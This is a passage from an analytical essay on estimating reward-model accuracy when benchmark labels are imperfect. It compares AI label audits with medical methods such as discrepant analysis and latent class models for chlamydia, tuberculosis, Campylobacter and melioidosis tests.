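The evidence on over-optimization is also mixed. Liu and colleagues at Skywork chose between versions of their first-stage reward model by accuracy on their own human-checked pairs, not on public benchmarks. But they tracked the average score on six public benchmarks as the data grew, and they advise others to stop paying for more data when such scores level off. Such decisions can favor data that suits the benchmarks, even if the data contains no benchmark items.

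A more innocent cause is possible, at least for RM-Bench. Many of its wrong labels favor an answer that is too short, and a reward model trained to ignore length and formatting might overcorrect and prefer such answers too. Breaking the 78% down by benchmark would help separate the possible causes. RewardBench 2 uses new prompts and came out too late to be one of the six benchmarks the team tracked, so high agreement with its wrong labels would be hard to explain by either tracking or old public data.

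Whatever the cause, the model seems good. It agreed with the human labels on 81.2% of pairs in a private set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. But the set came from Skywork, whose labeling habits could have shaped both the set and the model. This also matters for the study by Wang, Du and colleagues, which took its gold models from the same series.

### When the strong models are wrong

The audit's weak point is that GPT-5.4 decided which flagged labels were wrong. The method flags a label when strong models reject it, and GPT-5.4 is also a strong model. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct label, and GPT-5.4 may then mistakenly judge it wrong.

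Suppose that 180 of the top 200 labels are wrong and 20 are right, and that GPT-5.4 recognizes all 180 but makes the same mistake as the other models on 16 of the 20, judging those correct labels to be wrong. The audit's measured precision would be 98%, although its true precision is 90%. Shared errors would count as successes for the audit, just as they can for a reward model tested against AI labels.

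Land and Bikel repeated the analysis after removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models. The ranking hardly changed, and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. This shows that the flags didn't depend on GPT-5.4's own answers. They acknowledge that this check can't rule out a mistake that GPT-5.4 shares with the remaining strong models.

Land and Bikel's own reading of the flagged items is better evidence. It covered 522 items, by the counts they list. They also inspected 27 items whose label every generative model had rejected, which the curve-fitting had to leave out. They judged 22 of those labels wrong and the other five a matter of taste. GPT-5.4 also sometimes called a wrong label correct. It did so for an item that required at least ten palindromes, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts. But Land and Bikel knew that the method had flagged everything they read, and they don't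 give a precision figure for the 522 items to compare with GPT-5.4's.

Two groups of items suggest that the method flags some correct labels. A program checks the labels for Precise Instruction Following, yet that subset has the highest flag rate in RewardBench 2, at 21%. Some of the flagged labels favor a response that follows the instruction literally but neglects its purpose. In other cases, Land and Bikel found that the labeled response followed the instruction best and the models had preferred a more fluent one.

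The other group is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and two further experts had to answer correctly. The method flagged six of 165 questions, or 4%, almost the same as its overall rate. Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms, because weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. This is a harsh test, since the question writers designed the wrong answers to mislead people and a few of the official answers might be wrong. Still, it shows why a flag on a hard factual question deserves less trust than one on a botched recipe.

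Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, reached a similar conclusion with three sets of only six models each. Between 48% and 58% of GPQA questions broke the expected pattern of stronger models doing better, compared with 4% to 8% of questions in a mathematics benchmark. Hu and colleagues treat a broken pattern as a reason to review a question, not as proof that it is defective.

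This kind of method finds many real errors but looks less precise when outside experts check the results. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a different statistic based on the same idea to flag 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks. Reviewers with relevant knowledge then checked them, including two medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam. At most 84% of the questions flagged in any one benchmark were flawed. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compared many such statistics against existing lists of bad items and found that a simpler measure matched or beat those from item response theory.

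A similar check on reward model benchmarks would need experts who see neither the flags nor the models' arguments. If they labeled a random 200 of the 874 flagged items, their estimate of precision would have a margin of error of about five points, small enough to show whether GPT-5.4's 81% is badly inflated. They would also have to label a random sample of unflagged items to find wrong labels that match the strong models' judgments. Correcting only the flagged labels would leave these unflagged errors in place and move the benchmark closer to the strong models' judgments, whether or not those are correct.

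## Re-checking only the disagreements: chlamydia tests and repaired preference labels

Microbiologists tried a similar repair in the 1990s while evaluating new tests for chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection. The existing reference was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample. Culture rarely gives false positives, but it misses many infections because the bacteria can die before they reach the laboratory. The new tests copied the bacterium's DNA until there was enough to detect, so they could find infections in samples where nothing grew. Evaluations that used culture as the reference counted each of those infections as a false positive.

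Researchers therefore ran a third test on the samples where the DNA test and culture disagreed. If the third test agreed with the DNA test, they changed the reference result. They called this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

### One study before and after

*Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* used this method on samples from 274 women. It compared a DNA test (PCR) with an older test that stains the bacterium with a fluorescent antibody. The two tests disagreed on 28 women, and the researchers settled those cases with a third test, FISH, which detects the bacterium's genetic material. FISH confirmed infection in 11 of the 24 women who had tested positive only by PCR and in all four who had tested positive only by the antibody test.

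| | Before resolution | After resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Women counted as infected | 63 | 74 |
| Of these, positive on PCR | 59 | 70 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 93.7% | 94.6% |
| Women counted as uninfected | 211 | 200 |
| Of these, negative on PCR | 187 | 187 |
| Apparent specificity | 88.6% | 93.5% |

(The study gives 191 women as negative on both tests, but only 187 fits the total of 274.)

Nobody retested the 246 women on whom PCR and the antibody test agreed. If five of the 187 women with two negative results were infected, PCR's sensitivity would be 88.6% rather than 94.6%.

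### The dispute

In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, published in the *Lancet*, Hadgu (1996), a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, objected that the new test was helping to decide who counted as infected, and therefore its own score. A sample got a third test only if the new test had disagreed with culture, so retesting could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

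Defenders of the method replied that culture alone gave plainly wrong results. In the study above, the 88.6% specificity counts 11 women as false positives although another test confirmed their infections. By 1999, when Hadgu called the method "biased" and "unscientific" in *Discrepant analysis*, its supporters were claiming that it usually gave a less biased specificity than culture did.

Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the method usually makes the new test look too good, by an amount that depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how common the condition is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed that resolved figures are always higher than the original ones, but that either can be closer to the truth, depending on how the reference's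 errors are distributed.

### What a perfect arbiter misses

In the running example, the reward model and the labels make independent errors and agree on 740 of 1,000 pairs. A perfect arbiter reviews the other 260 and corrects the 80 wrong labels it finds. The reward model now matches the labels on 820 pairs, so its score rises from 74% to 82%, which overstates its true accuracy of 80%.

The extra two points are the 20 pairs on which the reward model and the label were both wrong. They agreed, so the arbiter never saw them. In general, a perfect arbiter gives the reward model credit for every pair it got right, which is a share a of all pairs. The reward model also keeps its credit for the pairs where it repeated the label's mistake, a share e × s:

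accuracy after arbitration = a + es

If the reward model shares 60% of the labels' errors, its score after arbitration is 86%.

Arbitration leaves an error of es, compared with e(2s − 1) without it, so it brings the score closer to the truth only if the reward model shares less than a third of the reference's errors. The defenders therefore had a point, because a DNA test can detect many of the infections that culture misses. Reward models may be less independent, since those in Land and Bikel's audit shared about 38% of the detected errors, more than a third, even without the Skywork model.

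An example in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows how arbitration can make a nearly correct score less accurate. A new test is right on 212 of 220 people (96.4%) and agrees with an imperfect test on 211 (95.9%). After a perfect arbiter settles the nine disagreements, the apparent agreement rises to 219 (99.5%), which is seven too many because both tests were wrong about seven people. Six of those seven have the condition, so the new test's sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, appears to be 97.8% when it is actually 86.3%.

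### When the arbiter makes mistakes too

The FDA also points out that settling disagreements by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. In the running example, a coin flip would raise it more than a perfect arbiter would, because it would settle half of all disagreements in the reward model's favor, including many where the label was right.

An AI arbiter is much better than a coin, but it may resemble the reward model. Suppose it backs the reward model in 90% of the disagreements where the reward model is right and in 30% of those where it is wrong. The reward model's true accuracy is still 80%:

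| Who settles the disagreements | Score with independent errors (s = 0.2) | Score with s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 74% | 82% |
| A perfect arbiter | 82% | 86% |
| An arbiter resembling the reward model | 86.6% | 89.8% |
| A coin flip | 87% | 91% |

Arbitration doesn't necessarily fix rankings either. In the earlier comparison of two reward models, B scored 80% and A scored 74%, even though A was more accurate. If a perfect arbiter settled each model's disagreements with the labels, B would still lead, 83% to 82%.

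Medical researchers still use the method. In 2023, *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* compared a new test for sexually transmitted infections with earlier results on 313 samples. The researchers ran a third test on 52 of the 53 samples with conflicting results, and it supported the new test in 34. The third test used the same DNA preparation as the new test, so a poor preparation could have made both miss an infection.

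### Gemini as arbiter of human labels

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used an AI model to arbitrate the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of conversations in which people marked the better of two responses.

The Google team first chose which of the 8,552 pairs in the test split to review. They showed a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, each conversation with both responses and recorded the probability it gave to the response people had preferred. They repeated this 15 times, each time adding a different similar pair with its human label as an example. A pair's score was the average change in log-probability, compared with the same figure for similar pairs. The team flagged the 450 pairs with the most extreme scores in either direction. The lowest scores went to labels whose probability dropped sharply when similar examples were added, and the highest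 went to labels that had a low probability without any examples.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that most contradicted it, and decided whether either label was clearly wrong. It identified 191 wrong labels. Some of these errors are hard to dispute. In one conversation, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The human-preferred response suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected one recommends a bus or an Uber.

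Many of the other verdicts are less secure. Song and colleagues gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Counting Gemini, at least two of the three models agreed that 118 labels were wrong, and all three agreed on only 38. Gemini had accepted about 20 of the 118, so roughly half of the 191 labels it marked wrong were also marked wrong by another company's model.

Any two of the models gave the same verdict on 60% to 68% of the pairs. Given how often each model found a fault, chance alone would produce agreement on 53% to 57%. Differences in strictness can't be the main reason the models disagreed, although Song and colleagues say they are. Gemini found a fault in 38% of the pairs and Llama in 35%, so if they had differed only in strictness, they would have agreed on about 97%.

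### How much the repairs changed the score

The team measured the effect on models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model can itself serve as a reward model, because the amount by which training has raised a response's probability works as a score. The table shows four versions of the training data, tested against three versions of the test labels:

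| Training data | Original test labels | 191 pairs removed | 142 labels flipped, 49 pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 69.19% | 69.18% |
| Gemini's confirmed errors removed | 68.76% | 69.53% | 69.57% |
| All flagged pairs removed, without Gemini | 68.79% | 69.67% | 69.71% |
| Gemini's confirmed errors flipped or removed | 68.96% | 69.76% | 69.77% |

Correcting the test labels raised every model's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The way the team chose pairs for review made an increase likely. Three language models rejected 61% to 70% of the flagged labels, compared with 35% to 39% of the labels in the whole test split. Even where Gemini accepted the flagged label, the three models rejected more than half of those labels. Wrong labels that language models accept would mostly have gone unreviewed, as did infections missed by both tests in the chlamydia studies.

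A bigger problem is that 69.2% isn't a reliable estimate of the true accuracy of the model trained on the original data. In a control experiment, Gemini also reviewed randomly chosen pairs, each beside its most contradictory neighbor, and judged 18.4% of their labels wrong, compared with 31.5% of the flagged ones. If the 18.4% is right, the test split has about 1,570 wrong labels and the audit repaired only an eighth of them. If the figure is mostly false alarms, many of the 191 repairs are probably false alarms too. Human verdicts on the random pairs would show which explanation is closer, but the team collected no new human labels.

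The gains from cleaning the training data are small and uncertain. Each row of the table is a single training run. A second run on the repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, scored 68.55% on the original test labels, barely above the 68.45% without cleaning. The clearest improvement was on the 142 test pairs whose labels were flipped. When the team continued training from a shared checkpoint, using five random seeds for each dataset, the repaired data gave 71.9% on those pairs and the original data gave 68.3%.

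Gemini's verdicts determined both the training repairs and the 142 test labels, so this gain could partly reflect imitation of Gemini. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained without any of Gemini's verdicts did best on those pairs in the table's runs, at 72.5%.

### Removing labels or flipping them

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama3-8B on cleaned and original versions of four datasets, one of which was HH-RLHF. Two of the approaches resemble arbitration. In one, GPT-4o scored both responses, and a label counted as wrong if the rejected response scored higher. In the other, six public reward models voted, and a label counted as wrong if more than half of them preferred the rejected response. The researchers then either removed the pairs with suspect labels or flipped the labels.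 A separate reward model scored the trained models' responses, with higher scores being better:

| Dataset | No cleaning | GPT-4o, remove | GPT-4o, flip | Majority vote, remove | Majority vote, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.11 | 5.77 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 5.75 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 5.30 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

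Removing suspect pairs worked better than flipping their labels every time. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the vote had rejected in HelpSteer2. Many of the prompts were vague or just greetings, so neither response could be very good. Flipping the label doesn't help in those cases, and some of the suspect labels were already right.

Song and colleagues got their best overall accuracy by flipping labels, although the differences between their cleaned datasets could be due to chance. They were also more selective, flipping a label only if Gemini had compared it with a similar case and found it clearly wrong. They generally dropped pairs when Gemini faulted both labels.

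The success of majority voting needs a second look, because a reward model graded the results of a vote among reward models. If they all like the same flaws, cleaning by vote would strengthen those flaws and still raise the score. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare responses to 200 prompts per dataset. Models trained on data cleaned by majority vote and removal won or tied 65% to 77% of the time against models trained on the original data. For removal based on GPT-4o's own judgments, the range was 47% to 73%. GPT-4o didn't generally favor its own cleaning, which makes the result for voting more believable. (Ties count as successes here, so even useless cleaning could score above 50%.)

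None of these figures measures how many of the removed labels were wrong or how many wrong labels remained. Yeh and Li acknowledge this and suggest a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels.

### Checking some of the agreements

A known remedy for the bias is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. In the running example with s = 0.6, the reward model and the labels agree on 820 pairs and are both wrong on 60 of them. If people check 200 of the 820 at random, they should find about 15 shared mistakes, or 7.3%. Each checked pair represents 4.1 pairs, so the estimate for all 820 is about 60 mistakes, or 6 percentage points of the score. Subtracting them from the arbitrated score of 86% gives the true 80%, with a margin of error of about three points.

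Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example with 3,000 samples, in which the new test's apparent sensitivity is 90%. Applying a perfect third test to 200 samples from each of the four combinations of results on the first two tests gives a sensitivity of 95.6%. Using the third test only where the first two disagreed would have given 98.6%, which is too high but closer to 95.6% than the original figure. Sampling from all four combinations takes 800 of the expensive third tests, while a simple random sample would need about 1,450 for the same precision.

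Checkers need to know what fraction of each group they sampled, and their verdicts need to be correct. The FDA accepts estimates of sensitivity and specificity from this design only if the third test is a reference standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues wrote in their 2019 review that research was still needed on whether such modified versions of discrepant analysis remove enough of the bias. With language models, an AI arbiter might approve the mistakes it shares with the reward model and the labels, and so mark most agreements as correct. Human experts are a safer choice, as is a program when it can check the answer.

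The FDA discussed the problem at an expert meeting in 1998, published draft guidance in 2003 and issued the final version in 2007. In the guidance, which isn't legally binding, the FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" and advises companies to report the original table of results instead of the revised one.

When the comparison test isn't a reference standard, the FDA also recommends replacing "sensitivity" and "specificity" with "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". The calculations are the same, but the new names don't imply that the comparison test is right. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1's 82.9% on the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2 should be called agreement with labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rather than accuracy.

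Agreement also depends on the mix of items tested. In the FDA's example with 220 people, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8% when the condition becomes rarer, though neither test has changed. A reward model that flags unsafe responses could likewise agree less often with an AI judge's positive labels only because a new benchmark contains a smaller share of unsafe responses.

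## Estimating accuracy with no correct labels: the Campylobacter tests

Repairing labels requires someone who knows the right answer, and for many infections, including Campylobacter, nobody does. Campylobacter is the most common cause of bacterial gastroenteritis worldwide. Laboratories diagnose it by culture, which means growing the bacteria from a stool sample, but they are fragile and sometimes fail to grow. Newer tests are faster and may miss fewer infections, but comparing them with culture raises the same problem as it did for the chlamydia tests.

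A latent class model does not require a trusted reference. It treats culture as another fallible test and uses only the number of patients with each combination of test results.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

The simplest case is three raters who compare pairs of responses and make independent errors. Define a rater's edge as 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

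2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (first rater's edge) × (second rater's edge)

Suppose raters A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 66%. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.24 and 0.32. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of A's edge:

0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36

A's edge is therefore 0.6, so its accuracy is 80%. The same calculation, which uses no correct labels, gives 90% for B and 70% for C.

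The agreement rates would be the same if the three raters were right only 20%, 10% and 30% of the time. Nothing in the data rules this out, so the method has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

Medical tests involve more unknowns, because sensitivity and specificity usually differ and the share of patients who are sick (the prevalence, π) is rarely one half. If errors are independent, the probability that a patient tests positive on tests 1 and 2 but negative on test 3 is

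π × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃

where Se is a test's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The first term covers sick patients and the second covers healthy ones. Multiplying these probabilities over all patients gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that make it as large as possible.

K tests can produce 2^K patterns of results. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so the data provide 2^K − 1 independent numbers, while the model has 2K + 1 unknowns. Two tests provide three numbers for five unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of accuracy and prevalence fit equally well, and the accuracies are not identifiable. With three tests, there are seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them if the errors are independent, but not enough to check whether they are.

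This matters because the calculation still gives a plausible answer when the errors are dependent. Suppose A, who is right on 80% of pairs, shares 60% of B's errors. They now agree on 82% of pairs instead of 74%, while C's errors remain independent of both:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if A shares 60% of B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 84.6% |
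| B | 90% | 90% | 96.2% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 67.3% |

The estimates overstate the accuracy of the two raters who share mistakes and understate the accuracy of the third. These wrong estimates reproduce all three agreement rates exactly, so more data would not reveal the error. Vacek (1985) showed in *The Effect of Conditional Dependence on the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* that ignoring positive dependence between two tests makes both tests' error rates look too low. Pepe and Janes (2007) derived formulas for the three-test case in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Test Performance* and concluded that the estimates have no basis when independence fails.

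### Two skin tests in two populations

Two tests can be enough if researchers use them in two populations. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, compared the standard skin test for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test, with the newer Tine test. Their data came from a school district in the southern United States and from the Missouri State Sanatorium:

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
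|---|---|---|
| Positive on both | 14 | 887 |
| Positive on Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
| Positive on Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Negative on both | 528 | 367 |

The two populations each supply three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and a prevalence for each population.

The second population helps because a disagreement between the tests probably has a different cause there. Few people in the school district had tuberculosis, so a positive Tine result with a negative Mantoux result was probably a false alarm. At the sanatorium, the same pair of results more likely meant that the Mantoux test had missed an infection. The fitted model estimates that the Tine test was wrong in about 8.5 of the 9 disagreements of this kind in the school district, and that the Mantoux test was wrong in about 31 of the 37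 at the sanatorium.

The estimated prevalences were 2.7% and 71.7%. The Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and gave false alarms in 0.7% of people without the disease, compared with 3.1% and 1.6% for the Tine test. These estimates depend on four assumptions:

- The two populations have different prevalences.
- Each test has the same error rates in both populations.
- The two tests make independent errors once the disease status is known.
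- The standard test does better than chance, which rules out the mirror-image solution.

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to accept. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests measured a skin reaction on the arm. Equal error rates are also doubtful if sanatorium patients were sicker and therefore easier to diagnose. Because six numbers determine six unknowns, the model fits the data perfectly whether or not the assumptions hold.

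One outside check supports the model's estimates of the false negative rates. Among 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates. This comparison can't test the false positive rates.

A much cruder method did about as well on these data. It treats the Mantoux test as perfect and estimates the Tine test's false positive rate from the school district (1.7%) and its false negative rate from the sanatorium (3.4%). The latent class model is more useful when no population has a prevalence near 0% or 100%.

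The prevalences still have to differ. If they were equal, there would be six numbers and at most six unknowns, but the second population's numbers would only repeat the first's. Jones and colleagues (2010) stressed in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing in the Absence of a Gold Standard* that having as many numbers as unknowns is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the unknowns are identifiable.

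*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) had already described the same kind of model for human observers who fill in patient records. It allows more than two possible answers, so each observer has a separate error rate for every way of confusing one answer with another. The fitting procedure alternates between using the current error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each patient and using those probabilities to update the error rates. Reliable observers therefore come to count more than unreliable ones. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the model to anesthetists rating patients' health and dentists assessing teeth.

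### Letting the tests share errors

Statisticians have two main ways to drop the independence assumption. One is to add a covariance term, c, for a pair of tests. Among sick patients, the probabilities become

both positive: Se₁ × Se₂ + c

both negative: (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂) + c

and each of the two kinds of disagreement loses c. A second covariance does the same for healthy patients. The tests' own accuracy limits how large c can be, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes. With sensitivities of 80% and 90%, c can't exceed 0.08, because no more than 80% of the sick can be positive on both tests. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simple formulas for such limits rarely exist for more than two tests.

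Covariances use up the available numbers quickly. The last column allows every pair of tests one covariance among the sick and one among the healthy, assumed equal across populations:

| Tests | Populations | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns with all covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
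| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

Even with five tests, estimating the full set of covariances would use every number in the data, leaving none to test the model. Researchers therefore usually allow dependence only where they have a reason to expect it. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* evaluated four tests on sheep and goats. Two were antibody tests that measure the same biological process, so the researchers included covariances for that pair. They did the same for the other pair, a DNA test and a culture, although some earlier studies had assumed those two were independent. The model therefore had 13 unknowns to estimate from 15 numbers.

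The other way is a random effect, an unobserved number for each patient that raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on several tests together. It could stand for the quantity of bacteria in a sample, since a heavy infection is easier for every test to detect. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, use the form

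sensitivity for patient i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βsᵢ)))

where sᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β is 0, the tests are independent. If β is 1 and a typical patient has a 65% chance of testing positive, the middle half of patients have chances between 48% and 78%.

A random effect can model the dependence among many tests with only one or two extra unknowns, because it assumes that the dependence has a particular shape. Real tests may not follow that shape.

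### Five tests on 623 patients

Asselineau, Paye and colleagues applied these methods to Campylobacter tests in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (2018). They had stool samples from 623 patients with gastrointestinal illness at hospitals in Bordeaux and Lyon. Every sample went through five tests. These were culture, a DNA test (PCR), and three tests that use antibodies to detect Campylobacter proteins (Ridascreen, Premier Campy and a rapid card test called ImmunoCard Stat).

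Culture was the usual reference. Its specificity should be very high, because little besides contamination can produce a false positive, but its sensitivity was in doubt. The three antibody tests may all be wrong on the same sample, particularly if they detect the same proteins.

The team compared three main models. One assumed independent errors and had 11 unknowns. The other two each added one random effect, which applied either to all five tests or only to the three antibody tests:

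| | Independent errors | All five tests dependent | Only the antibody tests dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted patients negative on all tests (522 observed) | 519.6 | 521.2 | 522.1 |
| Predicted patients positive on all tests (41 observed) | 34.2 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| AIC compared with the best model | +29.6 | +12.0 | 0 |

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, measures how poorly a model fits and adds a penalty for each unknown, so lower is better. The two dependence models have the same number of unknowns, so their AIC difference of 12 means the data are about 400 times as probable under the model that links only the antibody tests.

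By that model, 10.5% of the patients were infected, while 9.0% were positive on culture. Culture detected 82.1% of infections (95% confidence interval 70.2% to 90.1%). Ridascreen had a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 97.9%, and Premier Campy had 97.2% and 99.1%. A preliminary report of the study in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues, 2017) gave culture's specificity as 99.6%.

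Using culture as the reference would make Ridascreen look less accurate than the model estimates. Of roughly 65 infected patients, culture missed about 12. Ridascreen would detect nearly all of those 12 and also give false positives for about 11 or 12 uninfected patients, so about half of its apparent false positives would be real infections. Scored against culture, a positive Ridascreen result would seem to be right about 70% of the time, while the model's estimate is about 85%.

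The team checked the model more thoroughly than most studies do. Only 17 of the 32 possible result patterns occurred, which makes the standard tests of fit unreliable, so the team generated 500 artificial datasets from each model and compared the real data with those. The model with dependence among the antibody tests only narrowly passed the overall tests of fit, and the other two models failed. A separate check of each pair of Campylobacter tests still found unexplained dependence in two pairs. Removing the antibody tests one at a time changed the estimates little.

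Some dependence between the tests may remain that no such check would find. Laboratories cultured the fresh samples within four hours, but they froze the rest of each sample and thawed it for the other four tests. If freezing spoiled a sample, all four could have missed the same infection. The chosen model doesn't include this kind of dependence between PCR and the antibody tests. Asselineau and colleagues report that the other dependence structures they tried fit worse.

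### Models that fit alike and disagree

The best dependence structure was fairly clear for the Campylobacter data, but it isn't always. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that when there are few tests, models with different dependence structures can fit almost equally well yet give different accuracy estimates. Asselineau and colleagues, who had five tests, cite a recommendation to use at least ten.

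Keddie and colleagues found an example in data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The 320 patients were adults with fever at a hospital in northeast Thailand. Each had a culture and four blood tests for antibodies. All the models assumed that culture never gives a false positive, but they differed in where they allowed the antibody tests to share errors:

| | Nowhere | Among the infected | Among the uninfected | Among both |
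|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture: sensitivity | 61% | 60% | 74% | 67% |
| ELISA: specificity | 97% | 97% | 88% | 95% |
| IgG cassette test: specificity | 76% | 74% | 62% | 65% |
| Predicted patients positive on all tests (69 observed) | 49 | 63 | 49 | 65 |
| Predicted patients negative on all tests (60 observed) | 55 | 50 | 62 | 58 |

The model with dependence in both groups had the best predictive fit, but the two models with dependence in only one group fit almost as well. Those two estimated culture's sensitivity at 60% and 74%, which means culture misses either two in five infections or about one in four. The difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to treat patients with a negative culture.

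The width of the 95% interval also depends on the model. The interval for culture's sensitivity is 59% to 97% when the model allows dependence only among the uninfected, and 52% to 69% when it allows dependence only among the infected. A researcher who fitted only the second model would not know that a closely competing model allows values above 90%.

The predicted counts help somewhat in choosing a model. A model that allows dependence between tests only among infected patients predicts too few patients who are negative on all the tests, while one that allows it only among uninfected patients predicts too few who are positive on all of them. Nobody had fitted a model with both kinds of dependence to these data before, because earlier researchers thought dependence among the uninfected was negligible.

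### What happens when the dependence is wrong

Nobody can say which model came closest to the truth for real patients, so Keddie and colleagues simulated data from tests of known accuracy. Each dataset had 500 people, half of them infected, and five tests modeled on the melioidosis study. All five had a median sensitivity of 65%. The culture-like test had a specificity of 99% and made independent errors. The four antibody-like tests had a median specificity of 90%, and the simulations made their errors depend on one another among the infected, the uninfected, both groups or neither.

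The team generated 1,000 datasets for each of these four situations and analyzed every dataset in five ways. They measured both bias and coverage, the share of datasets in which the 95% interval contained the true value. A good method should have a coverage of about 95%. These are the results when the antibody tests shared errors among the infected:

| Assumption in the analysis | Coverage: antibody test sensitivity | Coverage: antibody test specificity | Coverage: culture specificity |
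|---|---|---|---|
| Culture is perfect | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All errors are independent | 80.4% | 95.4% | 8.3% |
| Dependence among the uninfected | 79.4% | 96.2% | 8.4% |
| Dependence among the infected (correct) | 95.5% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Dependence among both | 95.0% | 98.4% | 96.7% |

Ignoring the dependence biased the estimates most for culture, the one test whose errors were independent. The model underestimated culture's specificity, and the bias grew as the dependence became stronger. This was probably because some infected people were negative on all four antibody tests. When culture correctly detected one of these infections, the model tended to class the person as uninfected because the other four results were negative, and it then counted culture's result as a false positive. The same bias affected Rater C in the example with three raters, and it might affect a careful human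 who disagrees with four related AI judges.

Keddie and colleagues conclude that a latent class model with a false independence assumption is still much better than treating an imperfect reference as perfect, and the results mostly support this. Treating culture as perfect made the antibody tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points too low in every situation, and no interval contained the true specificity. For the antibody tests' sensitivity, however, treating culture as perfect gave intervals that contained the true value more often than the independence model's did, 89.1% of the time against 80.4%.

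They recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure it exists. When there was no dependence, allowing for it among the infected reduced statistical efficiency by at most 2%. But the model that allowed for dependence in both groups gave much less precise estimates for culture. It also failed the team's numerical checks in 3% to 13% of the datasets, which they left out of the results.

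The good coverage in the last two rows is also a best case, because the simulation gave all four antibody tests the same random effect with the same strength, and the analysis assumed this. In practice, two of the tests might be near copies of each other while the other two are only loosely related.

### What the hidden class means

The model divides patients into the two groups that best explain the pattern of results. Researchers call one group "infected", but the calculation doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* calls it a critical assumption that all the tests measure the same underlying disease state. Pepe and Janes argued that the estimates are clinically meaningful only if researchers first define the disease clearly and know how the tests produce their results.

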